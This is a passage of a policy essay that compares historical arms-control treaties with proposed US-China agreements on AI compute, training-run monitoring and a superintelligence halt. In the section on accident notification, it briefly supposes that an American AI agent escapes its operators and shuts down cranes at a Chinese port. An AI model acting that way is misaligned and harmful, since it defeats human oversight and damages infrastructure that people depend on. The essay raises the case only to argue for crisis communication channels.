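| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70% |

The United States also agreed to delay its last three heavy cruisers, so that Japan would have over 70% of the American heavy cruiser tonnage until 1936. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (text at NavWeaps) extended the pause in building capital ships to the end of 1936. France and Italy stayed out of the cruiser limits because France would not accept equality with Italy.

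### How the naval limits ended

In London, Japan got almost the 70% it had wanted in 1921, measured across all the smaller ships. Its navy resented the treaty anyway. Katō Kanji, by then chief of the naval staff, resigned in protest. In November 1930 a nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi, who had pushed the treaty through. Hamaguchi died of his wounds the following year.

Japan's army seized Manchuria in September 1931, in breach of the Nine-Power Treaty. In 1934 Japan demanded the same ceiling as Britain and the United States, and when they refused, it gave the two years' notice that the Washington Treaty required. Japanese delegates walked out of a second London conference in January 1936, and the limits lapsed at the end of that year. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders took the news calmly and were sure they would win an arms race,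 and the *Los Angeles Times* cheerfully announced one. The article cites the historian Stephen Pelz, who dates the race that ended at Pearl Harbor from the conference's failure.

Realists can point out that Japan never fully accepted its inferior share and left when it felt strong enough. But the political settlement broke down first, in Manchuria, while Japan was still keeping the naval limits, at least on capital ships. A third explanation, which Costlow takes from the historian John Maurer, is that Britain and the United States made a naval race look winnable to Japan. Congress had put off building ships that might have to be scrapped under a later treaty, and the American navy stayed below its limits for years, so the actual ratio of ships was more favorable to Japan than the treaty ratio.

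By 1941 the United States was rearming on a vast scale. Costlow quotes a Japanese government document from that September, which warned that American naval strength would surpass Japan's after the following autumn and that Japan would then have to surrender without a fight. This fear fits Fearon's theory of preventive war. Costlow thinks the naval treaties contributed to the fear by keeping the American fleet small for so long. But the treaties had expired almost five years earlier, and Congress could have spent more on the navy at any point.

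In June 1935, Britain and Germany agreed on a ratio between their navies without settling any of their disputes about Europe. The 1919 peace treaty had allowed Germany only a small navy, with no submarines. Under the new agreement, Germany could build up to 35% of British tonnage, and up to 45% in submarines, with the right to reach equality in submarines later. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939. The German surface fleet had still not reached 35%, so the main limit never forced Germany to give anything up. The agreement is the clearest case of an explicit balance without a political settlement, and it achieved very little.

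### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a plan to control nuclear weapons to the new United Nations commission on atomic energy. An international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines. Once inspections and controls were running, the United States would destroy its bombs. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States then had about nine bombs, and the Soviet Union had none.

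The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones, then work out controls. Neither side would take the first step the other wanted. The Soviet Union abstained when the commission approved Baruch's plan in December, and the plan could not succeed without Soviet support. Soviet scientists tested their first bomb in August 1949.

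Baruch's plan would eventually have left the United States and the Soviet Union with no bombs but unequal power. American scientists would still have known how to build one, while Soviet scientists would have had to stop before they found out. The Soviet refusal is strong evidence that a weaker state may reject a limit that preserves its rival's lead, even if the treaty's terms end in equality. A compute treaty that froze chips but left one country with better algorithms could look much the same to the country that was behind.

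But Stalin's government also had reason to reject foreign inspectors and the loss of its veto, regardless of how many bombs each side had. American officials who wanted to keep the monopoly had little incentive to ease the terms. We therefore cannot say whether Moscow would have accepted the same inspections if both countries had already had the bomb.

### The test ban and the three or seven inspections

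By early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors, which would also give them a chance to spy.

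Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government could accept, and neither came from a technical finding. Suppose a country carried out ten secret tests in a year with 100 suspicious tremors in all. If inspectors chose tremors at random and never misjudged one, seven inspections would have about a 53% chance of catching at least one test, and three would have about a 27% chance. Real inspectors would do better by picking the most suspicious tremors. No number of inspections would bring the chance of missing a test to zero, but a country considering secret tests might find even a 27% chance of exposure too risky.

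Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to explain why better science didn't settle the dispute. An explosion in a large underground cavity sends out a weaker signal, which might let a state hide a test. Neither side's position on the ban followed from the measurements alone. Opponents assumed that hiding a test this way would be easy and argued that any remaining doubt ruled out a treaty. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig such a cavity without being detected.

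The governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. In August 1963 they signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where each could detect the other's explosions from a distance. They left out underground tests, the only kind that would have needed inspectors.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty set no ratio between American and Soviet arsenals. The United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union when they signed it, and the treaty is still in force. The two countries could comply without agreeing on their relative strength because the treaty hardly affected it. Both carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing, moving them underground. The treaty ended the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public, but it didn't stop either country from designing new warheads. A cap on a country's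 stock of compute would restrict its strength much more directly.

Verification improved in the following decades. Daley describes an international group of scientists who spent 20 years developing and testing methods later used in the monitoring system for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty has not entered into force, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

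### An unequal bargain that lasted

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is far less equal than the naval ratios. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the ones that had exploded a nuclear bomb before 1967, and bars every other member from acquiring nuclear weapons. In return, the other members get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate disarmament in good faith. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Otherwise the bargain has held, and in 1995 the members made the treaty permanent.

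A limit can therefore last even if it makes inequality permanent, at least when the stronger states give something in return. But the treaty mostly binds countries that weren't competing for first place. Many of them had no weapons programme, and some had an American or Soviet promise of protection. The five nuclear states accepted no ceiling on their own arsenals. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a deal in which the United States and China kept all their compute and restricted everyone else's. A deal that required China to stay permanently behind the United States would be a much harder test of whether an unequal limit can last.

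### From unequal ceilings to equal ones

The superpowers first capped their long-range missiles in 1972, in two agreements known together as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty set equal limits on missile defences, which both governments feared would make nuclear war look survivable. The other agreement froze the number of missile launchers at unequal levels for five years.

| Launchers for long-range missiles | United States | Soviet Union |
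|---|---|---|
| On land | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| On submarines | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |

The freeze allowed the Soviet Union 38% more launchers than the United States. President Nixon accepted this because the freeze left out bombers and the number of warheads on each missile, and the United States led in both. Counting these advantages, each government could consider itself roughly equal to the other, although they never agreed on exactly how many American warheads equaled one Soviet launcher.

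That balance was hard to explain at home. When Congress approved the freeze, Senator Henry Jackson persuaded it to add a statement urging the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union. At Vladivostok in 1974, President Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed on an equal ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers for each country. Negotiators then spent almost five years turning this agreement into the SALT II treaty, which would have lowered the ceiling to 2,250.

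Vladivostok is the closest example in the record of rivals agreeing on a ratio before they wrote a treaty. The argument about who was ahead continued, and American critics objected that SALT II let the Soviet Union keep 308 especially heavy missiles, a type the United States didn't have. Parity also wasn't enough to get the treaty ratified. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote, and the Senate never took the treaty up again. Both countries still stayed more or less within the limits for about seven years, until President Reagan abandoned them in 1986. Relations were hostile throughout, but each side had reason to fear what the other would build without the limits.

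The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 avoided the need to agree on a ratio by setting the limit at zero. It banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Moscow accepted the larger cut because it had more missiles to destroy and because the treaty removed American missiles in western Europe that could reach Soviet territory.

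Costlow uses this treaty as evidence that politics comes first. In his view, the American position changed little between 1983 and 1987, while Soviet politics changed dramatically under Mikhail Gorbachev. If so, better relations made the agreement possible, as Gray would have expected. The treaty lasted several years longer than the good relations. The United States first formally accused Russia of breaking it in 2014 and withdrew in 2019. The Trump administration also complained that China, which had never joined, could build as many of the banned missiles as it liked.

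The ABM Treaty lasted almost 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 to build defences against smaller nuclear powers. Washington and Moscow were still equals, but the American government had become more worried about countries the treaty didn't cover.

### New START and China's refusal

New START, which took effect in 2011, gave the United States and Russia identical limits, including 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. By then the two governments had treated parity as the starting point for decades. Their relations collapsed after Russia's first invasion of Ukraine in 2014, but the limits stayed in place. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, after inspections had already stopped, but said it would still respect the limits.

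New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no caps on the two largest nuclear arsenals (Isachenkov and Keaten, 2026, *Trump administration accuses China of secret nuclear tests*). President Putin had offered to keep to the main limits, but President Trump turned him down. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that arms control is now impossible without China because its arsenal is growing so fast (Kimball, 2026, *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*). Another American official said the treaty had failed to curb Russia's arsenal (The Washington Times, 2026). A few days later, Russia's foreign minister said Moscow was still observing the limits for the time being (Arms Control Association, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*).

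The United States gave up a limit based on parity with Russia partly because of a third country. A ratio between two rivals can lose its value when a third power grows, even if both rivals still accept it.

China refuses to join nuclear disarmament talks because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put China's arsenal at about 620 warheads in January 2026, compared with 5,420 for Russia and 5,042 for the United States, about eight times China's total, according to UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair*. But the gap is closing. NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, cites Pentagon estimates that China's stockpile has nearly tripled since 2020 and will reach 1,000 by 2030.

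Two days before New START expired, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the nuclear forces of China, the United States and Russia were on completely different scales. He said asking China to join talks was "neither fair nor reasonable", Zhang (2026) reports in *China calls arms control talks with US, Russia 'neither fair nor reasonable'*. On the day the treaty expired, the same spokesman called its expiry regrettable and urged Washington to accept Russia's offer, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on February 5, 2026* (2026). He said China would stay out of disarmament negotiations for the time being.

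*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, says the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals should first make drastic, verifiable and irreversible cuts. All nuclear-weapon states should then join negotiations "when conditions are ripe". The paper doesn't specify how small the American arsenal would have to be first.

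China, the weaker side, wants the balance to change before it discusses a limit, which fits the realist claim. It may also simply want time to build. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* says Beijing has avoided serious talks by insisting that the countries with the largest arsenals cut first. China would make the same statements under either motive, and its behaviour would differ only if the United States and Russia made those cuts and it then had to decide whether to negotiate.

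The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they didn't start negotiating numbers of weapons. The Straits Times' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard* quotes Trump as saying it is psychologically difficult to tell a country with 4,000 weapons to give up half. After such a cut, the United States would still have about three times as many warheads as China has today.

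Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, proposes in the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France freeze the size of their nuclear forces while they look for a better arrangement. They could agree to a freeze quickly if all five wanted it, but it would hold China at about an eighth of the American arsenal, which resembles what Beijing already refuses. An equal ceiling at New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads would allow China to more than double its whole stockpile, and Washington says it wants to stop that growth.

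### The cases side by side

"During" in the table means that the parties settled the balance in the same negotiation as the limit.

| Case | When the parties agreed on a balance | How long the limit held | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | During, with a political settlement | 13 years | Japan demanded equality and gave notice |
| Geneva, 1927 | Britain and the US accepted parity beforehand | No agreement | Dispute over types of cruiser |
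| London, 1930 | During | 6 years | Japan demanded equality |
| Anglo-German, 1935 | During | Under 4 years | Germany renounced it |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Never | No agreement | Soviet refusal |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Never | 63 years so far | Still in force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | During, unequal | 56 years so far | Still in force |
| SALT I launcher freeze, 1972 | During, unequal | 5 years, then informally | Expired |
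| ABM Treaty, 1972 | During, equal | Almost 30 years | US withdrew |
| SALT II, 1979 | Before, at Vladivostok | About 7 years, unratified | US abandoned it |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | During, at zero | 31 years | US withdrew, citing Russian cheating |
| New START, 2010 | Before, inherited parity | 15 years | Expired; US wanted China included |

The twelve cases are a small sample, and they aren't independent. Washington and Moscow took part in all eight nuclear agreements, and Britain took part in all four naval ones. Lamberth and Scharre note that arms agreements build on each other, and that early deals between the superpowers made later ones easier. New START may have lasted 15 years as much because of habits the two governments had formed since 1972 as because of the parity written into it.

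Selection bias is a more serious problem. The table leaves out talks that never began, and China's refusal suggests that a disputed balance is one reason talks don't begin. Governments also find it easier to sign and keep a limit that barely restricts them. The longest-lasting limit in the table was reached without an agreed balance, but it let the superpowers keep testing underground. A ban on all tests might have led them to argue much more about which of them was ahead.

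Deciding when states agreed on their relative power also takes judgement. A realist could say that the superpowers had tacitly accepted a balance before the test ban, because the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had convinced both that neither could win a nuclear war. That may be true, but one could use the same reasoning to find a prior agreement behind almost any treaty that lasted.

Compute also differs from everything in the table. Lamberth and Scharre point out that the treaties of the late 19th and early 20th centuries restricted particular weapons or their use and never tried to stop the spread of the science behind them. The Washington Treaty limited battleships but not steel mills or shipyards, and a cap on compute would be more like a cap on steel. The technology would also change much faster. The delegates of 1922 scheduled a conference to review new technology after eight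 years. At its recent rate of growth, the world's stock of AI compute would increase about 14,000-fold in that time.

Nuclear negotiators could also tolerate an imperfect count, because extra warheads added little once each superpower was sure it could retaliate. Daley notes that some arms agreements rested partly on this mutual vulnerability, and that an AI race might offer no comparable basis for restraint if the winner could gain a lasting monopoly. There is also no known point at which extra compute, like extra warheads, would stop mattering.

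## Limits that leave the balance unsettled

Some proposals for AI follow the 1963 test ban, which has lasted without an agreed ratio of warheads. The United States and China would restrict what they both fear without settling which of them is stronger. The mildest proposals would only require notice of accidents, while the most ambitious would stop companies from training more capable models anywhere in the world.

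### Notice of accidents

Suppose an American AI agent escapes its operators and shuts down the cranes at a Chinese port. Officials in Beijing might mistake this for an attack. If Washington called within the hour, named the system and explained how to block it, that could prevent a retaliation that neither government wants. A channel for such calls, like the one Washington announced with Beijing in September 2026, leaves both countries with all their chips and models.

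In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sketch how the two governments might build on such measures. The governments could start by pledging not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or election systems. Later they could exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, covering each system's purpose, abilities and the data centres it runs in, but not its algorithms. The researchers present this path as hypothetical and don't recommend it as such.

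Even a report of an accident tells a rival what the system could do and how its operators lost control. A government might therefore delay reporting until it understood the accident better, or not report it at all. But a country whose rival keeps quiet is no worse off than it was without the channel, so the arrangement can survive much distrust. The arrangement also does nothing to slow AI development.

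### Declaring large training runs without capping them

Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, examines a more demanding bargain that he calls reciprocal warning. Each government would have to declare any training run above an agreed size before it began and let monitors follow it, but there would be no cap. Laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records under national law. A technical secretariat run by both governments would compare these records with chip inventories and other evidence, and ask for access to a site if it found a mismatch. The governments would agree in advance on what counted as a serious breach and on its consequences.

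Chinese officials may now learn what a new American model can do only when its developer releases it. If they heard about a four-month training run on its first day, they would have at least four months to prepare, and less reason to start an emergency programme because of a rumour. The monitoring has to work while the run is under way because, as Daley points out, discovering a secret run after somebody has finished and copied the model gives no warning. Inspectors could also miss a new ability that comes from letting an existing model reason for longer, since that requires no new training run.

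Daley thinks reciprocal warning makes sense if both governments expect AI development to continue, neither expects a small lead to turn into a lasting monopoly, and the drawbacks of a sudden mobilisation to catch up would outweigh the benefits of secrecy. He doesn't claim that these conditions hold. He writes, "Verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists." He also concedes that if a large enough lead would be permanent and decisive, the country behind might welcome warnings, but the country ahead would have little reason to join, because each warning would erode its advantage.

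Washington and Beijing could therefore exchange warnings whether their computing power stood at ten to one or at parity, without agreeing on a ratio. But both would have to believe that no lead either could achieve would be decisive. A realist could fairly call that a shared judgement about power, although it is much less than a settlement or an agreed ratio.

### A halt to dangerous training

The MIRI researchers' draft agreement, published in November 2025, goes furthest. It is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task, until somebody knows how to build it safely. The researchers think this could take decades.

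The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval, and smaller ones do not. Existing models may stay in use, but nobody may train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. These limits are low compared with the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in mid-2025. For a run that needs approval, the developer would have to show officials its code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would be at the site, and either country's inspectors could refuse permission.

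Governments would also have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities or monitor it in place. The table shows the researchers' estimates of how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the ban's threshold, and when authorities could register them. The third column extends their calculation to a run a hundred times as large as the threshold.

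| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Year 2 |

The researchers think intelligence services could probably find a cluster of 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be difficult to find. If they are right, the sites inspectors are likely to miss are too small for a very large training run, at least with today's algorithms. The articles give governments only 120 days to register every cluster, including the small ones the researchers expect to take two years.

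Better algorithms would steadily weaken these limits. The MIRI researchers use an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. After five years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could do what now takes 2.4 × 10²⁶. At the 16-fold rate in MIRI's later work on catching up, the same gain would take about two years. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, or let companies train them outside monitored sites. It also restricts work on better AI chips and better ways to make them. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in selected organisations. The MIRI researchers count roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies, few enough to make this conceivable, if unpleasant.

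New chips would be monitored from the factory to the data centre, and any factory that nobody could monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Governments would first impose sanctions and visa bans on violators. As a last resort, they could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The other members would promise not to retaliate if the action was measured. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. It could still face attack if it then tried to build superintelligence.

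### What the draft does to the balance

The researchers' agreement would let American companies keep running the models they have and would hold Chinese companies to the same ceiling on new ones. Washington would give up the chance to widen its lead of several months, which is less than the researchers suggest when they write that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI".

No article sets a ratio of chips, so the United States could keep its roughly tenfold advantage. Sales of finished chips between members would carry a presumption of approval, so China's stock could grow if Washington allowed the sales. The two governments would have to agree to each sale of chipmaking equipment, however. If Huawei's chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's, a ban on research into better chips could preserve that gap. The text leaves open whether a Chinese factory that worked out a technique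 already used in Taiwan would be making a forbidden advance.

In the agreement's governing council, by contrast, the United States and China would be equals. They would be its only initial members, and each could block the other. So the draft divides power in at least three ways. It gives the two countries equal votes, sets no rule on the number of chips, and could freeze the industry in which China most needs to catch up. The draft is similarly indirect about Taiwan's status. Taiwan isn't a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits nuclear inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The researchers suggest a similar arrangement for Taiwan's chip factories, which would spare both governments an argument about sovereignty.

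The equal votes make it hard to investigate either of the two big members. A surprise inspection needs the council's consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection of its own sites. The other would then have only its own intelligence and the option of acting alone. The exit terms have the same weakness, since nobody could make the United States surrender most of the world's AI chips if it decided to leave and race.

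Enforcement between the two would therefore rest on their ability to hurt each other. The ratio of their chips would also matter again if one government openly broke the agreement. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days, and with ten times as many, a run ten times as large in the same time. The researchers acknowledge that if the world's AI chips and the factories that make them were destroyed, superintelligence might take a decade or more to reach. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and because they think inspectors can verify how companies use the chips.

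### Why the ratio might not matter

The case for such a halt is the strongest form of the argument from shared danger. If superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it, a country's share of the world's chips doesn't change the result. Each government then needs only to be sure that the other isn't developing it in secret, which inspectors would check.

Past experience gives this argument some support. An article in War on the Rocks on American and Russian arms control finds that the two countries have reached agreements both when relations were tense and when they were better, and questions the assumption that agreements must preserve parity. Lamberth and Scharre think it may be easier to ban weapons that armies don't yet rely on, as governments did with blinding lasers, and nobody yet relies on superintelligence. They also find that complete bans have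 held up better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. The MIRI draft would ban superintelligence completely, but the ban depends on rules for ordinary chips, smaller models and research, and those rules have many exceptions.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, give a theoretical reason to think that inspections could make arms limits workable between rivals. States usually hide their weapons programmes, but a state can show that it is keeping a limit by letting its rival in to look. If the rival would discover cheating at once and could respond, it doesn't need to trust the state or believe that its intentions are peaceful. On this view, an unsettled balance isn't what stops rivals from limiting arms.

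### What else the inspectors learn

Coe and Vaynman argue that states rarely use this solution because access that reveals cheating can also reveal military weaknesses. Some invented numbers illustrate how assurance and security can conflict in their model.

- A deal to limit arms saves two states 10 between them. One of the states could arm in secret at a cost of 1, with a 20% chance of success, and success would be worth 40 to it. Cheating is therefore worth 0.2 × 40 − 1 = 7.
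- The other state rewards it for complying. It loses the reward if it succeeds, because its new weapons become known, or if inspectors catch an unsuccessful attempt.
- Even if it receives the whole 10 as a reward, it will comply only if inspectors would catch about 63% of unsuccessful attempts.
- If they would catch 90%, a reward of 7.6 is enough, and the inspecting state keeps 2.4.
- But suppose that war is the inspecting state's best alternative to the deal, and that the visits show it where to strike. If this knowledge makes war worth more than 2.4 extra, it will break the deal and attack.

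A deal is possible only if some level of access satisfies both states. Gan's model of an AI pause left this danger out.

Coe and Vaynman find the same conflict in three historical cases, which together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. They argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War, although it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other countries couldn't be sure that Iraq had given up its weapons programmes, and that doubt contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted general arms inspections that might have exposed its weaknesses, while France wouldn't accept limits without them because it feared Germany. Battleships were an exception because spies could count them. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each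 superpower could monitor from outside.

This is a serious rival to the realist explanation. It suggests that limits are rare because inspections are dangerous, whatever the ratio. But it doesn't explain the whole naval record. Spies could count cruisers as easily as battleships, yet Britain and the United States failed to agree on cruiser limits in 1927, and Japan later left the naval treaties over the ratio. In Coe and Vaynman's model, too, the state that might arm receives a better settlement of the underlying dispute in return for restraint. The model therefore shows how two states could avoid an arms race if they could agree on what that state should receive.

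How dangerous inspections are to a state also depends on the balance of power. Iraq had much more to fear from American inspectors than the United States would have had from Iraqi ones. China can risk showing Americans where its data centres are if it is confident that it could retaliate after any attack, but it will want to show them very little if it fears that American AI will undermine its nuclear deterrent.

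### Whether inspectors can tell what chips are doing

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask which technologies make this conflict worse. They classify 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armies and industry use them. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and access reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

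| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to limits | Warships and aircraft: limits with little access |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: limits with intensive inspections | Drones and cyber weapons: almost no limits |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner a "dead zone", although they don't claim that technology alone decides whether states agree. An agreement to limit only military AI would fall into this zone, because the same chips can train a medical model and a cyber weapon. The MIRI draft partly avoids this problem by limiting large training runs for everybody. Inspectors would only have to check whether a data centre was training a new model or running an old one, not whether the model was military. With 2025 algorithms, training needs much faster connections between chips than running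 a model does, so slow cables could keep a data centre from training.

This test may become less reliable because much of the computation in AI development has moved to post-training, which consists largely of running the model. The research limits are even harder to check, because a scientist with a new idea for training models looks much like one with an idea for drug discovery.

Chips also still have many uses. The MIRI researchers expect armies and intelligence agencies to own clusters above the limit of 16, and would allow less intrusive inspections there. They acknowledge that some governments might find this unfair. The lighter inspections would also create an obvious place to hide a forbidden training run.

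Earlier arms inspectors could sometimes work from outside a facility. Under the INF Treaty, for example, they weighed and scanned vehicles leaving missile factories. Inspectors could similarly measure a data centre's electricity use, heat and network traffic from outside. The MIRI researchers think these measurements would provide clues, but that reasonable assurance would probably need more, such as cameras, devices on the chips or inspectors inside.

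### How better monitoring could make agreement harder

Daley builds on both theories in three warnings about AI verification. One is that evidence of compliance reveals secrets. To check the size of a training run, a monitor may ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers also show how fast a country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

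He also warns that better monitoring can make spying easier. An AI system that can spot a hidden training run in power and network data can use the same data to work out a laboratory's schedule. The inspected government also has to worry about what future systems might discover in records it hands over today.

He also warns that politicians decide how much doubt is acceptable, as they did in the 1963 dispute over test-ban inspections. Officials would have to choose how large a secret run inspectors must be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability. Opponents of a treaty could cite every imaginable form of cheating as proof that nobody could verify compliance.

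Daley's main point is that these problems make each other worse. Suppose China fears spying and lets inspectors see only the total electricity use of its data centres. American officials are then less sure that China is complying, and senators who dislike the treaty demand the records of individual chips. China has more to lose from disclosing those, so it resists harder. If American analysts then develop better software, they may need less data to detect cheating, but China may decide that even the electricity figures reveal too much.

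Daley proposes to slow this cycle with what he calls filterability. Monitoring systems would separate information about whether a country is complying from everything else, and the inspected country could check what the systems had collected and passed on. He cites early work that reduced unnecessary disclosure in six narrow verification tasks, but says the idea that this would work against a hostile state is still conjecture.

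The MIRI draft takes nearly the opposite approach. Officials would have to protect confidential data, and inspectors couldn't carry storage devices out of a training site, but the agreement's technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments unfiltered. The draft would also gather chips in known places, partly to make them easier to disable if their owner breaks the agreement. These terms would help each government catch the other cheating, but they would also show it where to attack. A government would accept them only if it feared superintelligence more than it feared its rival.

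### How strongly each side must believe in the danger

The MIRI researchers think a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to motivate a halt. Whether it is enough for a government depends on how likely that government is to win the race and how it weighs extinction against defeat. Suppose a government values winning at 100, losing at 20 and a reliable halt at 50. The table shows how likely it must think a catastrophe is before it prefers the halt.

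| Its chance of winning the race | If it values a catastrophe at 0 | If it values a catastrophe at −1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Any chance | Any chance |
| 50% | Above 17% | Above 0.9% |
| 80% | Above 40% | Above 3.1% |
| 100% | Above 50% | Above 4.5% |

So a halt can be better than a race whatever the ratio, but the likely winner must be much more worried about a catastrophe than the likely loser to prefer one. In the right-hand column, where a catastrophe is ten times as bad as victory is good, the MIRI researchers' 10% is enough to make a halt better for every government. In the middle column, it isn't enough even for a government with an even chance of winning.

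The table also assumes that a halt is worth the same to both countries. If a halt left China with a tenth of America's chips, Beijing might value it at only 30. With a 20% chance of winning the race and a catastrophe valued at 0, Beijing would then accept the halt only if it put the risk of catastrophe above 17%. A better ratio of chips could persuade it at a lower estimated risk, so the division of power still matters to an argument that was meant to do without it.

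To be persuaded by the argument for a halt, governments also have to believe that superintelligence would be both powerful and uncontrollable. The MIRI researchers accept that a superintelligence that obeyed its makers might give them unrivalled economic and military power. A president who expected AI to become this powerful, but thought American engineers could control it, would have the strongest reason to race. The MIRI researchers don't think either government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

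If only one government is that worried, it matters which. Suppose Washington leads the race and fears a catastrophe, while Beijing doesn't fear one. Beijing may still accept a halt because it expects to lose. But it would see a secret breakout as an advantage, so American officials would need much better inspections than if both sides were afraid. They would also get less help from whistleblowers, whom the MIRI researchers expect to come forward partly out of their own fear of superintelligence.

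Beijing could also demand something in return for its agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes how a government that seems too eager for arms control may invite demands in unrelated disputes. American officials, for example, wouldn't want to secure a nuclear agreement by making concessions that helped Russia win in Ukraine. If Beijing knew that Washington thought the alternative was extinction, it might ask for concessions on Taiwan. Washington might then have to settle a question of power after all while in a weak position.

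If the frightened government is behind, it has less to bargain with, because a confident leader expects to gain more from winning than a follower can offer it to stop. The follower could threaten sabotage or war, and the MIRI researchers rely on the threat of force against states that wrongly expect superintelligence to benefit them. They hope that members would accept a limited strike without retaliating. But if two nuclear powers disagreed about whether there was any danger, the target would probably see the strike as an attack on its economy and armed forces.

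The two governments could begin with hotlines and declarations while they wait for their views to converge. But the MIRI researchers warn that delay makes a halt harder to verify, since chips spread and governments may build secret data centres. If companies meanwhile train a model that is dangerous simply to run, inspectors would have to monitor the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones.

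## Proposals that write the balance into the deal

The MIRI researchers left the ratio of chips out of their draft. Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, sets one and also gives each government a way to destroy the other's new data centres if the deal fails. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, companies would have built superintelligence in 2030 without the deal, which delays it until 2040.

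### How Plan A would work

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, lists the plan's principles in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The two governments would slow AI research, publish how their companies train models, let companies in other countries catch up, and make the build-up of chips reversible.

An outside reader's *Executive summary* of the plan lists the steps in order. Each country declares its computing infrastructure. Everyone then stops training new models, probably while inspectors check that data centres are running only old ones. After long negotiations, companies resume training under a joint set of rules. The first limit would take effect before the governments had agreed on the lasting terms, which is the order that realists say won't work. But China would have to concede much less in a temporary pause than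 in a permanent one, because it would have to tolerate a tenfold American advantage in chips only while the talks went on.

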